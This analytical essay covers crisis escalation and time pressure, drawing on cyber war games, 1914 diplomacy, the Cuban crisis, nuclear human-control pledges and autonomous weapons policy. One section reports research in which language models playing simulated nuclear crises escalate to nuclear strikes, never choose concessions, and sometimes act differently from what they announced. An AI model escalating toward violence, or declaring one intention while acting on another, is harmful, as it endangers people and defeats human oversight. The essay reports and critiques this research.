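Britain's new project is on the safer side so far. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will run inside organizations. Martin reports that this phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks at "machine speed". A system that counterattacked could also work at machine speed, so the limits on what the agents may do matter more than their speed.

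### A war game with 115 cabinets

No government has published a case in which leaders held a working cyber weapon against a rival's nuclear command during a crisis, so Schneider and colleagues simulated one in a war game. They ran it online, in Norway, Thailand and Argentina, and at military colleges, universities and a national laboratory in the United States. The 580 players included officials, officers, academics and students, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

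Teams of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, graver scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, without a live opponent.

The organizers assigned each team at random to one of four groups. The first group had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. The second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, which the study calls a vulnerability. The third had both, and the fourth had neither. The cards describing the exploit and the vulnerability had nearly identical wording and left the duration of the effect uncertain. Teams with the exploit also read that nobody knew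 how long the access would last.

The table gives the percentage of teams in each group that chose each action.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Exploit used, first scenario | Exploit used, second scenario | Nuclear weapons used, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 | 45 | 82 | 21 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 | about half the figure above | 92 | 11 |
| Vulnerability only | 28 | none available | none available | 0 |
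| Neither | 28 | none available | none available | 0 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the exploit. Teams that were vulnerable but lacked the exploit did not strike early to avoid losing their weapons, contrary to the usual use-it-or-lose-it argument. Among their players, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

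The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the cyber weapon alone, nineteen to combine it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four to use other attacks alone. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's prediction that a cyber advantage would draw in conventional forces. The players also trusted the weapon more than their instructions justified. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their second plan anyway.

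The game offers mixed evidence on whether access must be used early. More than half the teams that had only the exploit did not use it in the first scenario, although they knew it might not last, and many said they were saving it. These teams seemed patient, but they could not lose anything by waiting, because the organizers gave them the same exploit again in the second scenario. A real government could lose its access while it waited.

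Schneider and colleagues also describe a "more insidious" effect of vulnerability. To make sure they could still retaliate, many vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. The Soviet Perimeter system waited for signs of a nuclear explosion, but under this team's order, a commander who mistook a broken radio link for a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

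If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is roughly six teams and 11 per cent about three, so the difference could easily be chance. The contrast between about nine teams with the exploit and none without it is harder to attribute to chance. The organizers also deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and players knew that nobody would die. The game is therefore better evidence of how people reason with such a weapon than of how often leaders would fire nuclear missiles.

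### A record of restraint

Real cyber operations have mostly not led to fighting. Schneider's 2026 survey of the research covers datasets of cyber incidents, studies of hacking during conventional wars, war games and survey experiments. All of them suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises, and some suggest that they can calm a crisis.

Researchers explain this in different ways. Most cyberattacks do little lasting physical damage, and people react to them less emotionally than to bombs. Access to a target's systems is hard to gain and keep, which makes it a clumsy tool for coercion. Lonergan and Lonergan add that a secret, deniable operation gives both governments "breathing room", since neither has to answer in public. Mobilization in 1914 left governments much less breathing room once the call-up posters were up.

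Britain also did not go to war over recent cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organizations between January and May 2026, and that the agency's chief executive attributed three-quarters of the attacks on such infrastructure over the past year to hostile states.

A cyber operation may sometimes replace force. Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It is hard to prove that the two governments would otherwise have bombed the plant, and any substitution was temporary, since both attacked Iran in February 2026. Players in the war game reasoned similarly, and many chose the exploit as a "less escalatory option". But the exploit was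 meant to disable another state's nuclear command, so the belief that cyberattacks are mild could itself be dangerous.

Lonergan and Lonergan expect inadvertent escalation only under a narrow set of conditions, chiefly where cyber operations touch the systems that connect nuclear and conventional forces. The record covers few operations of that kind. Years of restraint over stolen data and damaged factories are good evidence of how states would respond to similar operations, but little evidence of how they would respond to an intruder in an early-warning network during a war. Most of these studies also predate the cheap AI agents of 2026.

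### Measuring how long access lasts

Intelligence agencies already hold the most useful evidence. For each network they break into, they would need to record when they gained access, when and why they lost it, and how long it took to replace. They could publish averages for old cases without naming any target. If access to a well-defended network typically still lasts for years, leaders in a five-week crisis have little reason to hurry. If it lasts for weeks and takes months to replace, they face real pressure to use it before they lose it.

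Schneider and colleagues could rerun their game so that teams that wait risk losing their exploit. Some teams would read that their access would probably last a year, and others that it might be gone by morning. A few teams that held back would then lose access before the second scenario. If the teams warned of early loss used the exploit no more often than the others, perishability would matter less than the confidence that comes with having the weapon. Adding a live opponent would show whether teams stay confident after the other side responds.

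To study entanglement, an exercise team could hide spying software in a copy of a command network and have analysts search the copy. The organizers would time how long the analysts took to say with confidence that the software could not attack anything, then compare that time with the minutes or days leaders would have in a crisis.

Automated response is easier to test because investigators have solved some old cases. Engineers could give the early evidence from those cases to a program that identifies attackers and count how often it identified the wrong country. The 1998 intrusion would be a good first test.

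## Do people and AI models escalate when decisions are rushed?

A brief opportunity to attack, such as a chance to seize the tunnels of Liège or exploit a flaw in an enemy's network, leads to war only if it changes what leaders decide. Researchers can study this by putting people through invented crises and varying how much time they have to decide. They have begun to do the same with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because armed forces already use such models for planning and analysis.

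### A nuclear tournament between three models

In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army, much like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. They had thirty actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more aggressive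 action generally gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead grew large enough.

Payne counted tactical nuclear strikes (on military targets) in 20 of the 21 games, nuclear threats against cities in 16, and all-out nuclear war in three. Eight of the thirty available actions involved giving something up, but no model ever chose one, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time. Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

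Twelve games had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The other nine could run to 40 turns. The table compares the two groups. Its win figures exclude games between copies of the same model. Its action levels use Payne's scale, on which 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
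|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Deadlines hardly changed how aggressively Claude and Gemini played, but GPT-5.2's actions became more than twice as aggressive on average. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind Claude on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had come to expect restraint, and Gemini twice dismissed its warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 struck.

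### What the deadline tested

Payne set deadlines as numbers of turns, and a model had as long to reason on turn 14 as on turn 1. His games therefore show how models behave when an opportunity is about to close, but not how they behave when they have to think fast. The models' situation was closer to that of Moltke, who feared that Germany's position was worsening by the day, than to that of a minister rushing to read telegrams at midnight.

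The game also stopped at the deadline, so nobody could retaliate after the final turn. A player that was behind with one turn left had almost nothing to lose by using nuclear weapons. Cooperation in repeated games tends to break down near a known last round for the same reason. A real president who launches a strike at the end of an ultimatum could still face retaliation afterward.

The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. One told the models that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. Two details suggest that the deadlines mattered. The mineral-rights scenario did not threaten national survival, yet GPT-5.2 escalated to a nuclear strike or beyond in both of its games there. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held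 back in earlier rounds of the "total annihilation" scenario, when it had no enforced deadline. But each comparison involves only a handful of games.

The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower than the headline figure of 95 per cent, or 20 games of 21. Payne counts any action at 450 or above as tactical use, but two of the rungs above 450 are threats to attack cities. He notes three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. King's College London itself described the 95 per cent as a figure for threats.

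Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. An average game lasted about 16 turns, with about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had a 9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one. A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose actions at that level more than 11 per cent of the time. Governments should still worry about the count by game, since a single strike in a crisis would be a catastrophe.

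The essay mainly criticises a rule that Payne added to imitate the fog of war. After a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher, and never with a lower one. This happened 46 times. In two of the three all-out nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and the rule raised it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game. The criticism is fair, and it weakens any claim about which model is the most dangerous. It weakens the finding about deadlines less, because an accident could only escalate a nuclear action that the model had already chosen.

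### Earlier and later tests of models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations over fourteen days. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations, and each nation had 27 possible actions to choose from every day, from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination.

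Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation began without a conflict. In some runs, the score rose unpredictably by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in one or two of every thousand actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

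These simulations all lasted the same fourteen days, so they don't test the effect of hurry. Their results also depend heavily on settings. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the neutral scenario with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Instructing it to think about ways of de-escalating before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions disappeared.

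Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict such models in national security work. But if fewer than fifty extra words can halve the escalation, a few careless or hostile words could presumably raise it, and in a crisis people would be writing in a hurry.

In the largest test of newer models, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight models. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

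GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's tournament. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the model's rate of nuclear answers rose by 4 percentage points, a far smaller change than in the tournament. The two measures differ, but the rules of Payne's game probably also account for much of the gap, because a single question has no running score, opponent to overtake or last turn.

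The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with three minutes to decide would ask once, see a single confident answer, and miss the inconsistency that asking five times could reveal.

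### Models and experts in the same game

Unlike the study by Jensen and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models' answers with people's. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, players set the rules for firing a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and they planned a response. Three versions of ChatGPT then played the same game, simulating whole teams of people.

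Models and people did not differ significantly on about half of the 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9, so newer models were not more humanlike. Not all the differences favoured escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

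Two other results make the models look like poor substitutes for a cabinet. First, the simulated players hardly disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony", and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The people whose temperaments mattered most in 1914, such as Nicholas II and Moltke, would have behaved much the same as one another in such a simulation. Second, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation.

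### People, machines and the clock

A commander who receives advice from a model can still reject it, though automation bias may stop them. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the recommendations were wrong. These rates depend on the task, and the range is too wide to help much in predicting what a missile-warning officer would do. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study of overconfidence in AI concerns what users know and does not establish what happens when they are short of time.

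The best evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells on tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate, and did some of the slides under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which used the same kind of task, reliance on the AI averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The increase was small, but participants felt almost as sure of their answers under time pressure as without it.

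Another experiment, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), had a similar result. Under time pressure, people were worse at telling when to follow the AI's advice, and their accuracy fell. When they stood to lose money instead, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) also took longer over AI-supported diagnoses when told that more was at stake. So high stakes make people slow down if they have time, which they may not have in a crisis when the other side is mobilizing.

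The nearest military experiment is a set of crisis simulations that CSIS ran in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces and the other did not, so the experiment did not test the effect of rushing decisions.

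The groups behaved alike in most respects. Both mixed diplomacy with military pressure, and neither rated the risk of nuclear war higher than the other did. In the last round, after the rival's broad conventional attacks, the group that did not know about the rival's AI hit back significantly harder, hoping that a strong blow would end the fighting. With so few players, the other comparisons could have missed fairly large effects, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that AI is harmless. The simulation also varied only what players knew about the rival, not their advisers or how long they had to decide.

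Players responded to their uncertainty by looking for ways to slow the crisis down, through diplomats, third parties and extra surveillance. Those who knew about the rival's AI also talked about attacking the systems that helped the rival's leaders decide, to give people on both sides time to respond. The rival could see this as an attempt to blind its leaders before a larger attack, so trying to slow the crisis could speed up a war.

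### Players and leaders

Nobody dies in these games, so players may take more risks than real presidents would. Payne thinks that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. In Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), Zhao, a scholar at Princeton University, suggests that the problem with AI models may go beyond a lack of emotion, because they may not understand "stakes" as people do. Rivera and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that models learn from scholarship, which covers how wars escalate much more than how they wind down.

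A fixed menu of options can push players toward or away from escalation. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. Most of those answers combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original menu also left out consulting an ally, signalling in private and asking for more information, which all take time, so the results could not show whether a player wanted more of it. The CSIS players had a wider menu, but their rival escalated whatever they did, so the simulation could not show whether patience would have worked.

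Real leaders might also be less restrained than players. They can be exhausted or afraid of losing office, unlike a model trained to be agreeable. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that it lost every open-ended game against the other two models. Payne adds that the human record is short. The world has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and every crisis between great powers has ended without their use, so historians can't know how close restraint came to failing.

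### Back to the three views of 1914

The best experimental support for the view that timetables force wars comes from GPT-5.2, which went from the most restrained player to roughly as aggressive as the others when it faced defeat by a set deadline. Time pressure also made people slightly more likely to accept a machine's advice, which fits the worry that a commander's approval can become a formality. But nobody has yet shown that people choose more violent options in a military crisis when they have less time to think.

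People who think leaders chose war in 1914 can point to the other two models, Claude and Gemini, which played about as aggressively under the same kinds of deadline as they did without one. In a scenario about alliance commitments, two copies of GPT-5.2 played forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within sixteen. If crises with the same deadline and scenario can turn out so differently, the character of the players matters a great deal.

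The claim that faster information gives leaders more time has the least evidence, because no experiment gave players the hours that a faster staff had saved. Elbaum and Panter found, encouragingly, that making a model reflect before acting reduced escalation. Payne's result is less encouraging. His models often identified signs that an opponent was about to strike and still predicted restraint, and more information would not have helped when they misread what they had. Gemini, for example, wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real attack, then forecast only a threat.

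### Separating the clock from the adviser

An armed force that adopts AI usually gets a faster pace and a new source of advice at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The pathology experiment separated them by comparing four groups, one for each combination of AI or no AI and time pressure or no time pressure. A war game could use the same four groups. The table gives invented percentages of teams in each group that choose to attack.

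| | Plenty of time | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff only | 20 | 30 |
| Human staff and AI adviser | 25 | 50 |

In this example, hurry alone adds 10 points and the adviser alone adds 5. If the effects added up, the last group would be at 35 per cent. It is at 50, so the combination accounts for another 15 points, perhaps because hurried teams stop checking what the adviser tells them. Researchers who compared only the top-left and bottom-right groups would find a rise of 30 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from hurry, the adviser or the combination.

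The human staff and the AI would have to give the same recommendations, including a few deliberately bad ones, so that only the source of the advice differed. Teams with little time would need a real time limit, measured in minutes. A separate version could copy Payne's deadlines by telling some teams they would lose territory by waiting, while giving every team the same time to think. Payne could test models similarly by running each of his scenarios with and without a deadline, and by limiting how much text a model may write before it answers, which is its closest equivalent to thinking time.

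The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 20 to 35 per cent under time pressure, researchers would need about 140 teams with plenty of time and 140 with little. The cyber war game had 115 teams, and Lamparth and colleagues had 48. Testing whether an AI adviser adds 15 percentage points to the effect of time pressure would take about four times as many teams as the 280 needed to detect that effect alone. Models are cheap enough to run hundreds of thousands of times, so researchers could sensibly use them to choose which versions of the game are worth recruiting people for. Models could not replace the people, because simulated teams behaved much the same whether their members were pacifists or sociopaths.

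## Which pauses and human checkpoints would help?

Leaders who fear being rushed into a bad decision can try to gain time. Between 25 July and 1 August 1914, governments proposed or tried at least five pauses. None prevented the war, but they failed for different reasons, some easier to fix than others.

### The pauses of July 1914

Austria-Hungary waited until the French president was leaving St Petersburg before it delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, at six in the evening on 23 July. The other powers received copies the next morning, about a day and a half before the deadline. Russia asked for an extension, and Britain supported the request. On 25 July the foreign minister, Berchtold, was on a train to the emperor's summer residence, so the Russian chargé d'affaires in Vienna had to telegraph him, and he refused the extension.

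Waiting would have done Austria-Hungary very little military harm. The next day Conrad told Berchtold that the army could not begin operations against Serbia until about 12 August. Berchtold wanted to declare war quickly anyway because he feared that the other powers would use the interval to mediate, and he objected to an extension for the same reason.

On 26 July Grey proposed that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet him in London while Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia held off from military operations. A similar conference in London had helped keep the Balkan wars of 1912–13 from spreading. France and Italy agreed, but Germany refused. Bethmann Hollweg explained that he could not bring an ally before a European court over its quarrel with Serbia. Jervis notes in his introduction to a forum with colleagues that Grey's efforts came only at the last minute. The proposal was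 late given the mobilization timetables, but on 27 July hardly anyone in Berlin yet felt the fear that makes governments compromise.

Wilhelm II had a more practical idea. On the morning of 28 July he read Serbia's reply, decided that it removed every reason for war, and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and hold it until Serbia kept its promises. Vienna declared war the same day. Bethmann did not forward the proposal until that night, and he told the German ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold the Austrians back. Grey suggested something similar on the 29th. Neither Wilhelm nor Grey seems to have known that Conrad planned to invade Serbia from Bosnia, in the west, rather than through Belgrade. His troops crossed the Drina on 12 August and did not enter Belgrade until December.

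By the early hours of 30 July Bethmann had changed his mind, mainly because Grey had warned that Britain might not stand aside. At about three in the morning he telegraphed Vienna that Germany would honour the alliance but would not let Austria-Hungary ignore its advice and drag it into a world war. That evening Moltke urged Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once and promised that Germany would do the same. Berchtold compared the two messages and asked whether Moltke or Bethmann was in charge in Berlin. Moltke's telegram probably did not decide the matter, because Emperor Franz Joseph had already agreed to general mobilization that afternoon, but it removed any reason to reconsider. Bethmann sent another plea at nine in the evening, then weakened his own case by suspending it before midnight, after the general staff told him more about Russia's preparations.

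France was the only power to pause on its own. On 30 July its ministers ordered troops near the German border to stay about ten kilometres back, so that a stray patrol could not start a war and Britain could see who the aggressor was. General Joffre put up with the order because it did not interfere with mobilization, and the government lifted it on 2 August. The order probably helped France's case in London. It could not restrain Germany, whose plan called for an attack on France whatever French troops did. When Germany declared war on 3 August, it accused France of air raids that had not happened.

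### The quarantine of 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. They argued in secret for six days, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop weapons shipments to the island. He announced it on 22 October and it took effect on the 24th. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered most of the ships carrying arms to stop or turn back, and on the 28th he agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

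The quarantine gave both sides days to negotiate because cargo ships are slow. American commanders could also let a doubtful ship through, as they did with the tanker Bucharest on 25 October. Kennedy could still order an air strike the next morning, but he could not have undone a strike. Unlike Grey's proposed conference, the quarantine put pressure on the Soviet Union while the talks went on.

The pause gave Soviet crews time to get their medium-range missiles ready by the end of the Cuban missile crisis. It also nearly failed at sea and in the air. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the missile site if that happened, but he held back. The same day American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts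 the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals in advance, but the submarine's crew apparently never received it.

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Horowitz's thought experiment in which autonomous warships enforce the same quarantine by firing on any vessel that crosses the line. In theory this would strengthen deterrence by leaving the last decision to the Soviet captains. But Khrushchev might have thought the Americans were bluffing about the ships, and a malfunction could have started a war. Kennedy would also have lost the choice of letting the Bucharest pass. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Payne's argument that software built to expect a purely rational opponent might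 have made mistakes in 1962 that both governments avoided.

### Tests for a useful pause

These cases suggest five questions to ask of any proposed pause. The table gives rough answers, and "cheap" means that the pause puts the side that has to wait at little military disadvantage.

| Pause | Before forces move? | Visible to the opponent? | Cheap to wait? | Civilians know the plans? | One channel of command? |
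|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer ultimatum, 25 July | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Grey's conference, 26–27 July | Mostly | Yes | Fairly | No, in Berlin | Yes |
| Halt in Belgrade, 28–30 July | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Bethmann's telegram, 30 July | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| French withdrawal, 30 July | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuban quarantine, 1962 | Before any fighting | Yes | Fairly | Mostly | Mostly |

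The longer ultimatum passes almost every test but still failed, because Berchtold did not want a settlement. The French withdrawal also does well, but it failed because the German plan took no account of it. Passing these tests can help only governments that are at least undecided about war. Bethmann was undecided on 30 July, but by then his pause failed nearly every test.

Dennis Phua's RSIS commentary adds four questions for a government that has just received an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if later information changes its assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow future options before anyone is confident about what the warning means? The history also supports asking the last three, since Soviet ships could easily have been sent back toward Cuba, but a pilot's death could not be undone.

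A pause helps only if the opponent notices it, which seems to contradict the history, since Phua treats visibility as a danger. But he is concerned with precautions, which can look like preparations for attack. A government could therefore try to hide its precautions while making its restraint public. Russia tried this in July 1914, but German intelligence officers discovered the precautions within about two days. Hiding a precaution is safe only if it stays hidden, so governments usually do better to choose precautions that would look harmless if discovered.

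### Human decisions on nuclear use

The most widely accepted human checkpoint is the requirement that a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2025 the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2025) found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep this requirement. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* listed seven that had made some statement of this kind, but not Israel or North Korea.

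| State | Most relevant statement | Covers the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| Britain | Human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use (June 2022) | Yes, in a joint paper of August 2022 |
| France | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (August 2022) | Yes |
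| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, agreed by Xi and Biden (November 2024) | No |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges others to endorse it | Yes, by endorsing a declaration at a 2024 summit in South Korea |

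The last column matters because most false alarms begin with errors in the information leaders receive. A president who decides alone, but relies on a screen filled in by software, would satisfy the Chinese and Indian wording. The American wording would also require a person to be involved in preparing that information, though nobody has agreed what that person must do. Russia's statement describes its current practice but does not commit it to continuing. Perimeter might well fit that description, since leaders would switch it on and officers would fire it.

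The pledges do well on the timing test because governments make them in peacetime. A state whose forces can survive a first strike also loses little by waiting for a human decision. The pledges do badly on visibility because outsiders can't watch a launch procedure. A UN resolution described in South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* urges states to publish national policies on human oversight, which would at least give other governments something to question. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers have no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

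Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. Moltke's arguments were most persuasive in that same situation. A state that signs when tensions are low may not feel bound once it fears that its commanders will be killed within ten minutes.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers conventional weapons, which the nuclear pledges do not. Designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to what it attacks. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions.

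Three senior U.S. officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. One of the three is always the under secretary of defense for policy, a civilian. Bethmann never had this kind of peacetime check on the surprise attack at Liège. But the officials review weapons, not war plans, so a combination of approved weapons could still leave a president with no small-scale option.

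The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although a defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human has always been in the loop under it. Pentagon officials have defined a human "in the loop" as an operator who must select and authorize each target, while one "on the loop" can only step in to stop the weapon. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships from the senior review. This exemption is reasonable, since an officer cannot approve each shot at a swarm of incoming missiles, and shooting down a missile is much less likely to start a war than firing one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act entirely on their own count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. An order could quickly change that policy.

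The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets or courses of action can therefore shorten a commander's thinking time without undergoing this review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials should treat the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system.

The text may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Annual reviews can keep the rule up to date with the technology, but they also make it less reassuring to rivals, who cannot count on next year's version.

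Congress may write more human checkpoints into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), a Senate committee's draft would require ways to intervene or stop a weapon, records of how it chose targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping with nuclear targeting. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which has proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds.

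### Hotlines

In 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The following summer the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. They chose text because a written message leaves less room for mishearing and gives the reader time to think.

During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft had suddenly taken off from their carriers. They were going to help an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked, but Soviet officers watching on radar could easily have drawn a worse conclusion. A hotline is useful in such cases because it lets a government explain a movement that the other side can already see.

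A direct phone line between armed forces can also help. On 10 May 2025, the operations chiefs of the Indian and Pakistani armies agreed to a ceasefire by telephone. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department institution, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert had circulated in the hours after an Indian strike that day. A government can use an established line, with known people at each end, to check whether a recording like that is real.

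Hotlines don't help if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. They also fail when the person talking does not control the army. Nicholas II and Wilhelm II had what amounted to a private line in July 1914, but their telegrams delayed Russia's general mobilization by less than a day. Another problem arose on 30 July, when Vienna received conflicting messages from Berlin through two channels.

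### Delays, readiness and trading halts

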